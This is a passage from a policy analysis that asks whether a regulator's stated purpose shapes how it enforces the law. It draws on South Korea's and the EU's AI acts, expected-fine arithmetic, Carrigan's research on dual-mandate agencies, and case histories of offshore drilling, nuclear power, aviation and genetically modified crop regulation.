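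Companies try to work out how strict a regulator will be before they spend money on compliance. In South Korea they had clearer hints than the purpose clause. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece on the draft decree, notes that the government renamed the law's central body from the "National AI Committee" to the "National AI Strategy Committee". MSIT described the grace period on fines in its documents as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry could also have added to the statute's list of high-impact uses but chose not to. Article 1, the purpose clause, still opened with rights and dignity, but a company lawyer would have learned much more about enforcement from the ministry's papers.

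### What a company stands to lose

A standard formula from the economics of law enforcement makes those expectations more precise. A company that thinks only about money complies when

p × F > C,

where p is the probability that the regulator detects a breach and punishes it, F is the penalty, and C is the cost of complying.

A company with a turnover of $50 billion faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion under the EU's 3% cap for model providers and about $20,000 under South Korea's cap.

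| Chance of the maximum fine | Expected fine, 3% cap | Expected fine, KRW 30 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15 million | $200 |
| 10% | $150 million | $2,000 |
| 100% | $1.5 billion | $20,000 |

If proper risk management costs this company $10 million, the EU fine alone justifies complying once the chance of the maximum fine is above about 1 in 150. The Korean fine alone never does, because even a certain fine would justify spending only $20,000. MSIT would have to impose the maximum 500 times to match the cost of compliance.

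Those Korean figures are too high for frontier AI, because a developer can ignore its Article 32 duties until MSIT orders it to comply, then comply and pay nothing. The cap matters more to a start-up. One with revenue of $1 million would risk a fine of 2% of revenue for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

The operative provisions fix the maximum fine F, and a purpose clause cannot raise it. The clause might still affect p, the probability of a fine, for example by encouraging a ministry to hire more or fewer inspectors. Raising p from 1% to 10% adds $135 million to the expected EU fine and $1,800 to the Korean one. So if purpose clauses influence regulators at all, the effect on large companies should be greater in the EU, where the maximum fine is much larger.

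The formula leaves out several costs that may be larger than the fine. Regulators can sometimes take a product off the market. If the company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, or $10 billion a year, a two-month ban on those sales would cost it about $1.7 billion in revenue, more than the maximum fine. A company can also lose customers and government contracts when a regulator criticizes it publicly.

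A promotional ministry has some leverage of this kind because it hands out things that companies want. If the same company earns 1% of its turnover in South Korea, or $500 million a year, it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials who shape public purchasing and fund AI infrastructure. A dual mandate could therefore make companies more likely to comply, if the ministry is willing to threaten to withhold these benefits.

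### Reasons to doubt that the purpose does the work

The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in the 1960s that laws often work as symbols. They reassure the public that someone is dealing with a problem, public attention moves on, and organised interests get most of what they wanted. Carrigan and Poole cite him for the point that politicians sometimes care more about how voters receive a law than about how officials carry it out. They also cite Terry Moe, another political scientist, who argued that politicians sometimes design agencies to be ineffective. In one of their examples of political manoeuvring, President George W. Bush at first opposed creating the US Department of Homeland Security, then supported it partly to avoid losing a policy fight. He gave its agencies new security tasks without larger budgets, which in effect cut the money for their older programmes.

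Min describes the regulatory side of South Korea's law as "largely symbolic", and Edelman's account fits that side quite well, since the law promises to protect dignity but has tiny fines. It fits Japan's act less well, because that act mainly promises to promote AI and the government has budgeted money to do so.

Some evidence from the United States suggests that purpose clauses are more than symbolic. Stack finds that Congress negotiates over them just as it does over other provisions, which would be odd if nobody thought they mattered. In *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes*, Shobe (2019) argues that reading a law in light of its enacted purposes is more likely to match what Congress intended than looking up isolated words in dictionaries. Both arguments are about courts, though, and a clause could matter to judges but have no effect on inspectors.

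A more serious problem for anyone comparing countries is that a government's wish for growth may produce both the promotional clause and the lenient regulator. Purpose and enforcement would then match almost perfectly, even though deleting the clause would change nothing. To separate the effect of politics from that of the clause, we can look at cases where politics changed and the law stayed the same. Carrigan and Poole describe one at the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work. In 1981 President Reagan appointed Michael Connolly, who was sympathetic to business, as its general counsel. The commission's lawsuits fell almost immediately, and rose just as abruptly when he left. The effect was large and the purpose of the laws had not changed, though this is only one agency.

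### Why the EU writes about markets

The wording of a purpose clause may also depend on the legislature's legal powers. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power to, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights or regulate AI. Its lawmakers therefore based the AI Act largely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them replace differing national laws with common ones to improve the internal market.

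The Court of Justice has enforced this limit. In 1998 the EU used its internal-market powers to adopt a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany and several tobacco companies argued that the directive was really a health measure. According to the Court's press release, *The Court Annuls the Directive on the Advertising and Sponsorship of Tobacco* (2000), the judges annulled it after finding that banning advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade in those products. They accepted that health could be a decisive factor in an internal-market law, as long as the law improved the market. The judgment itself (Court of Justice, 2000) held that the treaty gives the EU no general power to regulate the internal market.

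Drafters learned to explain how their laws help the market. Recital 3 of the AI Act states that some member states were already exploring national AI rules and that differences between such rules could fragment the market. Marušić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, thinks Article 114 is a strong basis for the Act to the extent that the Act prevents such differences. She thinks the basis is weaker if the Act's real purpose is to protect rights and the market benefit is incidental, much as in the tobacco case.

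Article 1 of the AI Act is poor evidence of how strict EU lawmakers wanted to be, because they would have had to mention the market even if they had cared only about safety. Japan's and South Korea's parliaments have general legislative powers, so their purpose clauses are probably better evidence of what the drafters wanted. But if Gill-Pedro is right about the courts, the market language in Article 1 could still weaken enforcement later, whatever the reason for including it.

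### What each view predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations about other industries and about the AI regulators themselves. Several of them may be true at once.

| If this matters most | Cases should show |
|---|---|
| Courts applying the purpose clause | Regulators winning or losing lawsuits because of the stated purpose; little effect where nobody sues |
| What overseers can measure | Neglect of safety wherever promotion is easier to count, even under a protective clause; improvement when safety gets its own staff and budget |
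| Deterrence | Compliance that follows the size and likelihood of penalties and lost sales, whatever the stated purpose |
| Symbolism | Protective clauses with little enforcement, and activity that fades once public attention moves on |
| Politics behind both clause and enforcement | Enforcement that changes with the government or agency head while the clause stays the same |
| Legal form | EU laws with similar market language but very different strictness |

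## Do regulators told to promote and police the same industry perform worse?

Most of the evidence that American agencies score worse when they combine regulation with another job comes from Christopher Carrigan, a public policy professor at George Washington University. He doubts that such agencies should be split up, which is the conclusion politicians usually draw from it.

### How 144 agencies scored

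Carrigan's (2012) Harvard dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, used ratings that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Budget examiners graded each programme's design, planning, management and results, with input from the agency that ran it. Carrigan kept only the results grade, which measured how far a programme had met its goals. He gave each of 144 agencies a score out of 100 by averaging its programmes' results grades, with more weight on better-funded programmes. He counted an agency as a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.

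| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies with both jobs scored 9 points lower than all the others, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.017). The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and political leaning, and also when he compared agencies within the same department. The Cato Institute's review of his later book reports that multiple-purpose regulators scored 32% lower than other regulators and 17% lower than non-regulators. The dissertation's averages give shortfalls of 24% and 15%. The review's figures are how much higher the other two groups scored than the multiple-purpose regulators.

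The two groups' scores overlap a lot despite this gap. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a multiple-purpose regulator picked at random would score higher than another agency picked at random about 37% of the time.

President George W. Bush's budget office awarded the scores, and agencies with a more conservative reputation scored higher. A conservative shift about as large as the difference between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with a score 11 points higher, more than the whole gap for multiple-purpose regulators. Carrigan controls for political leaning, but mostly with a measure for whole departments. More basically, the scores show whether a programme met its goals, and a safety agency with modest goals can meet them while people get hurt.

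The second job in this data could be almost anything, so not all 38 agencies promote an industry, but one result still bears on promotion. Carrigan found that these agencies' regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, so both jobs went about equally badly. Critics of dual mandates expect the policing to suffer while the other job flourishes, and the multitask model predicts the same wherever legislators can see promotion more clearly than safety. The scores don't fit that pattern, but they don't refute the model, since a rating based on stated goals would miss safety work that nobody had set a goal for.

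Running several kinds of programme doesn't explain the gap either. Agencies that combined grants, loans or research with other programmes did not score significantly worse than the rest. Apart from the regulators, only agencies that combined services delivered directly by federal staff with other programmes scored significantly worse.

Carrigan then tested whether employees' confusion about their agency's goals explained the performance gap. In surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29% of staff at multiple-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. Accounting for this narrowed the gap only from 9.5 points to 8.2.

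Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) gives a more specific explanation. Agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same target. Staff who must both support and restrain the same companies become unsure which comes first, which helps explain the worse performance. By that account, a ministry that subsidises farmers and inspects lifts faces little risk of this problem, while MSIT is exposed to it because it funds South Korean AI companies and can also fine them.

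### The oil regulator that did three jobs

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels, the largest in US history. A month later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up the agency because its missions conflicted. The national commission on the spill similarly concluded that combining them "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals" (quoted in Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*).

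Carrigan thinks this explanation leaves out too much, and his argument is strongest on tax collection. MMS managed revenue collection from Colorado and oversaw offshore drilling from the Gulf coast, with different kinds of staff in each place. The agency's best-known scandal, in which employees accepted gifts from oil companies and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts, happened among the Colorado staff. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) also reports his argument that Congress would probably have noticed if tax collection had been undermining safety. Congress's complaints were about tax collection itself. Between 1986 and 2009 GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, wrote 34 reports on the agency's revenue collection and seven on its offshore work.

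Leasing is harder to rule out as a cause. The same tightly knit division handled leasing and safety regulation. Carrigan accepts that this made it possible for safety to lose out, but he attributes the outcome to decisions by politicians and the public. In *Reform in Real Time*, he counted the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified. Twenty-two dealt with offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, but only one did in the 14 years before the spill, and it was mainly about drilling on land. A 1995 law waived the government's royalties on many deep-water leases, although the technology to drill there safely was not yet available. In 1990, Americans polled by Gallup favored putting the environment ahead of economic growth by nearly four to one, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 points.

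Some evidence in the dissertation makes the safety side look worse than this. The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana, which oversaw drilling, had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from offshore operators until about 2007. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some were lifelong friends of people there. That closeness came from hiring locally, so an agency with no leasing duties would probably have had it too.

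Politics and structure are compatible explanations, though, because pressure to drill reaches a regulator more easily if the same managers also sell leases. Carrigan shows that the pressure was strong, but not that a separate safety agency would have given way to it just as much.

### What a combined agency gains

The Interior Secretary created MMS in 1982 to combine offshore work because splitting it between two agencies had failed. One agency sold the leases while the other managed them and collected the royalties. The House Appropriations Committee blamed this arrangement for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars", and a commission estimated that the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in royalties.

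Carrigan's main theoretical point is that goals can conflict even when the tasks behind them depend on each other. Studies of where oil lies under the seabed help some officials decide what to lease and help others check how companies develop a field. Revenue collectors need production figures from the people who oversee production. MMS kept its revenue staff apart from the rest, which protected each side from the other's priorities, but the revenue staff then struggled to get the data they needed. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) sets this argument out as a formal model and finds that putting competing missions in one organisation can be better than separating them when the tasks need coordination.

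The 2017 book version, Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?*, adds that an agency can keep conflicting teams apart internally, that political priorities shape its choices anyway, and that one agency may handle changing circumstances better than two. An AI ministry might benefit similarly. If its engineers help to build national computing centres, they will know what a developer's estimate of its training compute should look like, while an agency that only inspects would have to hire people who know this.

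How much this matters depends on how often the two jobs need the same information. Carrigan shows that this overlap was large in the oil industry. Officials probably learn less about the safety of a finished model from giving research grants to AI companies.

### Split in 2011, merged again in 2026

In *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (Policy Perspectives, 2018), Carrigan warned against the urge to reorganise an agency after a disaster. The breakup of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) shows why. Interior moved revenue collection to a separate office in 2010 and divided the offshore division into a leasing bureau and a safety bureau in 2011. The two bureaus still shared a New Orleans office and a computer system, and the team that planned the split listed at least 49 points where they depended on each other.

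Much else changed at the same time. Interior halted deep-water drilling for several months, set stricter rules for well design and blowout-prevention equipment, and required oil companies to adopt formal safety plans. The Obama administration also asked Congress for a budget increase of 36% over its original request for 2011. These changes would probably have made drilling safer under the old structure too.

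The safety bureau was slow to use its independence. In 2012 GAO reported that Interior was changing its inspection and penalty programmes without having assessed whether it could still inspect drilling rigs every month. Four years later, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the bureau was still relying on investigation policies from before the spill. A follow-up GAO report blamed weak leadership. The bureau later met all of GAO's criteria for its restructuring, after a director pushed through more than 180 management actions, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. GAO was judging how well the bureau ran itself, so its findings don't show that the bureau had become stricter or that drilling had become safer.

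Separation brought one clear gain. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson that a safety official now attended the regular meetings with the department's political leaders. Before the split, offshore safety had mostly come up after an accident.

The Trump administration has since reversed the reform. In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that put leasing and safety back into one agency, the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The two bureaus had about 1,500 staff under President Biden and about 1,000 by the spring of 2026. The administration wants 874, with 42% less funding. If offshore accidents rise in the next few years, it will be very hard to tell whether the merger or the cuts caused the increase. The effect of the 2011 split is also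 hard to isolate, because funding rose at the same time.

### Nuclear power in the United States, 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the plants. According to Carrigan, years of allegations that its safety programmes were too weak led Congress to divide it in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a separate energy agency took over promotion.

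The AEC had begun to change before then. In 1971 its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the nuclear industry that the commission's job was to serve the public interest and that it would no longer fight the industry's battles. The statute still directed the agency to promote nuclear power at the time.

The NRC opened in January 1975 with a protective mission, but it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC.

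The larger changes in enforcement came after the accident. The NRC stationed inspectors at every operating plant, stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and required many plants to make costly modifications. In 1980 Congress gave it the power to fine up to $100,000 per violation per day, up from $5,000. The split itself had brought no new powers and changed rather little in the four years before the accident. It may still have helped, since after 1979 no one inside the agency had a legal duty to support the industry.

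### American aviation, 1996

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) comes closest of all the cases to a change in wording alone. A 1958 law required it to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. That October, Congress passed a law with a section headed "elimination of dual mandate". The law made safety and security the agency's highest priorities and deleted "promoting" from its list of aims. The FAA still had to encourage and develop civil aviation, and Congress did not split it up.

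The FAA changed its enforcement before Congress changed the law. It grounded ValuJet in June, more than three months before Congress acted, and the agency's head of safety regulation left the same month. The FAA also reviewed how it oversaw new airlines, and the government paid for more inspectors. In July another airliner, TWA Flight 800, exploded off Long Island and killed 230 people, which led to a presidential commission on aviation safety.

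The fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA. Deleting the word probably had little to do with this, because a joint programme of the FAA and the industry was studying past crashes and introducing specific fixes throughout that decade, and aircraft and cockpit warning systems were improving around the world.

Later events also suggest that the new wording didn't keep the FAA from deferring to the industry. In 2003 the agency began an initiative that treated airlines as its customers. By 2007 an FAA supervisor was letting Southwest Airlines fly planes that had missed required checks for fuselage cracks. After two inspectors reported it, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed abroad, killing 346 people, after the FAA had left much of the model's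 certification to Boeing employees. Congress had encouraged such delegation, partly to save money and time.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. An earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and critics blamed the agency's closeness to the industry. The government's August 2011 plan would have moved nuclear regulation to the Environment Ministry (Carrigan). Parliament went further and set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission attached to that ministry, which opened in September 2012.

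Enforcement became far stricter. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. The NRA issued tougher standards in July 2013, and from that September until August 2015 none of the reactors ran. In 2021 it barred the owner of Fukushima Daiichi from operating the country's largest plant because of security failures, and the ban lasted more than two and a half years. In 2024 it formally rejected a restart for the first time, because of a possible active fault beneath the reactor.

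Most of the NRA's first staff came from the old agency, so new people cannot explain the whole change. But they now worked under an independent commission and much stricter standards, and the law restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 the NRA roughly doubled its staff by absorbing a technical organisation. Public opinion had also turned against nuclear power, and courts and local governors kept some reactors closed for their own reasons.

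The NRA's founding act aims to protect life, health, property and the environment. But the Atomic Energy Basic Act still aims to encourage the use of nuclear energy, and parliament strengthened the act's support for nuclear power in 2023. A promotional basic act and a strict regulator coexisted because a separate law gave the regulator its powers. No such law accompanies Japan's AI act.

The separation between Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, and the industry ministry has weakened a little since then. In 2022, former ministry officials held the top three posts in the NRA's secretariat, and its staff met ministry officials informally to discuss extending reactors' lifetimes.

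### The ADVANCE Act of 2024

The U.S. Congress has recently moved the wording in the other direction. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would be efficient and not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The agency's safety duties stayed in force. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a statement that still begins with protecting public health and safety, but describes doing so by "enabling" the use of nuclear technology.

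This change is a better test than the others in one respect, because no disaster led to it. Licensing has since become faster. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, compared with an original schedule of 27 months.

But reviews were already speeding up before the new mission statement. The NRC took about 26 months to approve a test reactor from the company Kairos Power in December 2023, and about 16 months to approve the next one in November 2024. The second review was easier because the design was very similar and the site was the same. The ADVANCE Act also reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors and made it easier for the NRC to hire staff. Then in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to plan staff cuts, and in June he dismissed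 one of its commissioners. Any faster reviews in late 2025 could therefore reflect the White House deadline as well as the new mission statement.

Accidents can't settle whether the wording made plants less safe. The United States has about 94 power reactors. The NRC's benchmark for the risk of serious damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If the real risk is at that level, the chance of at least one such accident somewhere in the country over ten years is about

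1 − e^(−94 × 10 × 0.0001) ≈ 9%.

If the NRC's new mission doubled the risk of an accident, the chance of one in ten years would be about 17%. Ten years without an accident would therefore be the most likely result whether or not the mission had raised the risk. Researchers would have to look at more frequent signs, such as safety equipment failures, inspection findings and how often the NRC rejects a weak application. Fewer inspection findings, however, could also mean that inspectors had become less strict.

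### Wording, disaster and money

None of these cases isolates the effect of a purpose clause. Legislators tend to rewrite an agency's mission after an accident or when a new political majority wants something different, and they usually change the budget or the leadership as well. Comparing the agency before and after therefore measures the combined effect of the new mission, the other changes and the events that prompted them. More cases of this kind wouldn't help much, because they would have the same flaw.

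Schlesinger changed the AEC's attitude three years before Congress divided the agency, and the FAA grounded ValuJet before Congress changed the FAA's aims. In both cases officials became stricter under the old promotional wording, so that wording cannot have been what kept them lenient before. The FAA's treatment of Southwest shows that officials can also become lenient under protective wording. Japan's example suggests that a basic act can keep promoting an industry if the regulator has its own statute, staff and powers.

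From this record, I think accidents, leadership and resources matter most to how well a regulator performs, who employs the inspectors matters less, and the statute's wording matters least.

That ranking could still miss slow effects. A mission statement may influence who applies to an agency and who gets promoted there, and such changes take decades to show. In 2026 it is too early to see any such changes at the NRC, and Congress may well rewrite the mission again before they could be seen.

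## Did permissive and precautionary laws on genetically modified crops lead to different enforcement and safety?

Genetically modified (GM) crops allow a fairer comparison than oil drilling or nuclear power, because the United States and the EU had to decide on the same products, from the same few companies, at about the same time. Most GM crops carry a gene from another species that, for example, makes maize produce its own insecticide or lets soybeans survive a weedkiller. American officials announced in 1986 that existing laws were mostly enough and that they did not want to hold back a young industry. Starting in 1990, the EU passed special laws that banned the sale of any GM crop without approval. In 2019, according to the industry-backed group ISAAA, American farmers grew GM crops on 71.5 million hectares, roughly 640 times the area in the EU, where farmers grew them on about 112,000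 hectares.

A reader of the purpose clauses alone would not have predicted such a wide gap. The EU based its first law on GM crops on its power to improve the internal market, and it adopted the precautionary wording that people associate with Europe only after governments had stopped approving new crops.

### Existing laws in the United States

When President Reagan approved the American policy in June 1986, the White House (1986) predicted that biotechnology would become "a major industrial force". The policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), came from a working group that wanted enough regulation to protect health and the environment without "impeding the growth of an infant industry". The group concluded that existing statutes covered most of the new products. Using them would protect the public sooner than waiting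 for Congress to pass a single new law, which would have had to cover foods, drugs, pesticides and crops at once.

Three US agencies share the regulation of genetically modified (GM) crops. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), looks for plants that could damage other plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those that GM plants make themselves, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles food safety. According to *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a 1992 policy said that agencies should judge a product by its traits and risks, not by how it was made, and should step in only where the benefit of reducing a risk exceeded the cost of oversight.

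APHIS never quite followed the first of these principles, because its rule depended on how the developer had made the plant. From 1987 it required permission to plant a GM crop outdoors if the developer had used material from a plant pest. Most developers had, because the usual method relied on a bacterium that causes tumours in plants. To free a crop from regulation, its developer had to petition APHIS with extensive data and persuade the agency that the crop posed no pest risk. By July 2008 APHIS had approved 73 of 113 petitions, and GM varieties made up 80% of American maize and 92% of soybeans.

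Under the 1986 framework, companies were supposed to demonstrate a product's safety to an agency before selling it, but since 1995 the FDA has relied on voluntary consultation for GM food. A company sends in a summary of its tests and waits for a letter stating that the agency has no further questions. In 2001 the FDA proposed making notification mandatory, but it had not finished the rule by 2008. FDA officials told GAO that the voluntary system worked and that companies did not sell GM crops before receiving the letter. Japan's AI act relies on similar cooperation, though the FDA can also use an older food statute to act against unsafe products.

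### How the EU stopped approving crops

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) cites Article 100a of the treaty, which later became Article 114, the basis of the AI Act. A recital states that environmental action should be preventive. A company applied for approval in one member state, and if that country's authority was in favour, the others had 60 days to object. If any objected, the Commission proposed a decision and governments voted on it. If ministers could not settle the matter within three months, the Commission was supposed to adopt its own proposal.

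Although the rules of this procedure lean towards approval, approvals stopped in October 1998. Mad cow disease had badly damaged trust in food regulators, and campaigners and supermarkets had turned against GM food. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Those five countries had 30 of the 87 votes, and a decision needed 62, so no approval could pass without the support of at least one of them. The Commission had the power to approve crops after a deadlock but did not use it. The next approval, for imports of a GM sweetcorn as food, came in May 2004.

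No legislature had voted for this halt, and no provision of the directive allowed one. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium in practice between June 1999 and August 2003, causing "undue delay" in breach of the WTO agreement on food and plant safety. It found the same delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It also ruled against bans by six member states on crops the EU had already approved, because the governments had not based them on a proper risk assessment. The panel objected to how officials had applied the law, and did not decide whether GM food is safe or whether the EU may require approval before sale.

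By then the EU had replaced the law. The objective clause of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) begins "In accordance with the precautionary principle", the idea that authorities may act against a possible serious harm before the science is certain. The directive's legal basis was still the internal market, but it limited approvals to ten years and required companies to monitor crops after sale. The European Parliament (2001) recorded that France and Italy, two of the five blocking countries, abstained when the Council adopted it. Regulation 1829/2003 then created a single EU procedure for GM food and feed, which included a scientific opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, and required sellers to label food with more than 0.9% GM content.

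Approvals stopped under a law whose wording focused on the market and restarted after the EU had written precaution into the objective clause. If the wording had driven officials' decisions, the order should have been the reverse. The stricter law may have helped to restart approvals, because the governments blocking them had made labelling and tracing rules a condition of ending the block.

### Eating GM crops and growing them

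After the restart, the EU mostly approved crops for import. Under the 2003 regulation, governments have seldom had enough votes to approve or reject a crop, so the decision falls to the Commission, which has usually approved it as food or animal feed. European farm animals therefore eat large amounts of imported GM soya. But in GAO's 2008 list of GM maize types, the EU had approved many for food or feed and only three for all uses, including planting.

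In 2015 the EU stopped trying to get its members to agree on growing GM crops. Directive 2015/412 lets a government ban the cultivation of an EU-approved crop for reasons unrelated to safety, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. A government can also ask the company to exclude its territory from the approval. By that October, 17 member states had asked for their whole territory to be excluded, and regional governments in Belgium and the United Kingdom had asked for theirs. The companies did not contest the requests. The opt-out gave a legal basis to national bans like those the WTO panel had faulted for lacking scientific support, but it does not cover imports. One insect-resistant maize, approved in 1998, is still the only GM crop that EU farmers grow commercially, mostly in Spain.

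Romania's entry into the EU came close to an experiment. GAO lists Romania among the countries that had approved Monsanto's weedkiller-resistant soybean for all uses, and in 2006 its farmers grew the crop on more than 100,000 hectares. They had to stop when Romania joined the EU in January 2007, because the EU had approved the soybean for import but not for cultivation. The farmers, soil and seed were the same as the year before, so the change in law ended the planting. The operative rule requiring approval was responsible, and a different objective clause would not have changed the outcome.

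### Recalls, inspections and fines in the United States

The best-known American enforcement case involved StarLink, a maize that made its own insecticide. In 1998 the EPA approved it for animal feed but not for people, because the insecticidal protein resembled known allergens. Farmers planted it on less than half a percent of the country's maize land. In September 2000 a campaign coalition called Genetically Engineered Food Alert reported StarLink in taco shells, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Post-Market Oversight of Biotech Foods*. Cross-pollination and shared storage had mixed it with ordinary maize.

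The response was fairly quick once the problem was public. Food companies recalled more than 300 products, and USDA bought StarLink maize at a premium of 25 cents a bushel, which the developer, Aventis, agreed to repay. The CDC, the US public health agency, identified 28 people who had apparent allergic reactions and had eaten maize products that might have contained the protein. Blood tests later found no evidence that the protein caused the reactions. Economists estimated that farmers lost between $26 million and $288 million, or 0.2% to 1.9% of that year's maize sales. The EPA stopped approving crops for animal feed alone.

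GAO counted six cases up to 2008 in which unapproved GM crops got into food or feed, or into crops meant for them. Outside laboratories, not regulators, discovered four of them. USDA inspectors found one, in which maize that the company ProdiGene had engineered to make a pig vaccine was mixed into 500,000 bushels of soybeans. USDA ordered the soybeans destroyed and fined ProdiGene $250,000. After another lapse in 2004, USDA and ProdiGene reached a settlement that permanently bars the company from applying to run field trials, a harsher sanction than any fine in the Korean AI act.

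Most enforcement was milder. USDA handled 320 actual or possible violations between 2003 and 2007 and closed more than half with a letter confirming that the developer had complied or had returned to compliance. It referred about 5% to its investigators, the only route to a fine. The largest fine was $500,000, the legal maximum, against the Scotts Company over a weedkiller-resistant grass. Inspectors found violations at only 4% of the permits they checked and 2% of the lower-risk trials, but they had no budget for genetic tests around the fields, and companies themselves had reported most of the known violations. The low violation rate is therefore fairly weak evidence of how much pollen escaped.

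The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Controls Over Issuance of Genetically Engineered Organism Release Permits* (2005) found worse problems with the regulator's oversight than at the test sites. Auditors visited 91 sites in 22 states and saw relatively few violations. But APHIS, the USDA agency that regulates the trials, did not always know where the test fields were or whether anyone had planted them. It approved most trials without seeing the company's plan for containing the crop. Two large harvests of drug-producing plants had sat in storage for over a year without the agency's knowledge. It had missed some of the inspections it had publicly promised, and it had acted on one of 11 violations missing from its database. At one site, passers-by could have picked and eaten a crop that the FDA had not cleared.

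APHIS accepted most of the 28 recommendations. It declined to review containment plans in advance for lower-risk trials, arguing that its performance standards worked. Ten years later, the auditors' follow-up, *Controls over APHIS' Introduction of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, concluded that the agency still needed to tighten its control.

APHIS sits in a department that promotes American farm exports, so these findings fit the multitask model, in which officials neglect whatever their overseers cannot see. But exports also gave companies a reason to prevent contamination. In 2006 traces of an unapproved GM rice turned up in American supplies, and several importing countries banned some US rice or demanded tests. An environmental group put the worldwide cost at $741 million to $1.285 billion. The lower figure is more than a thousand times the maximum USDA fine. The rice's developer,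 Bayer, agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million to settle their lawsuits. Companies planning field trials had much more to fear from foreign buyers and American juries than from APHIS.

### A looser rule and the court that struck it down

APHIS spent 15 years trying to rewrite its 1987 rules. In 2008 and again in 2017, it proposed to start checking whether a GM plant could become a harmful weed, but it withdrew both proposals. The rule it adopted in 2020 left out the weed check. It also exempted GM plants that conventional breeding could have produced, along with plants whose combination of species, trait and mechanism APHIS had already judged safe. Farm and environmental groups sued, and in December 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California threw out the whole rule (*Order re Summary Judgment*, 2024).

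The groups' argument that came closest to relying on the law's purpose failed. The Plant Protection Act of 2000 makes the department responsible for easing trade in farm products in ways that reduce the spread of pests and weeds. The groups argued that this required APHIS to use its power over weeds. The judge disagreed because, under the sections granting that power, the Secretary "may" use it. The groups also pointed out that Congress had told the department in 2008 to "improve" its oversight, but the judge replied that "improve" does not mean "increase".

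APHIS lost because it had not explained its reasoning. It had argued for years that its rules missed weed risks, and two audits had found the same problem, yet in the 2020 rule it claimed that the existing weed regulations "have functioned well" and addressed none of those concerns. It based the exemption on the view that conventional breeding is an acceptable baseline of risk, ignoring a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study that had called this assumption scientifically unjustified. The judge upheld the exemption for familiar trait combinations, where APHIS had acknowledged the contrary evidence and answered it. At least 99 plants had already qualified for the 2020 exemptions, and the ruling did not affect them.

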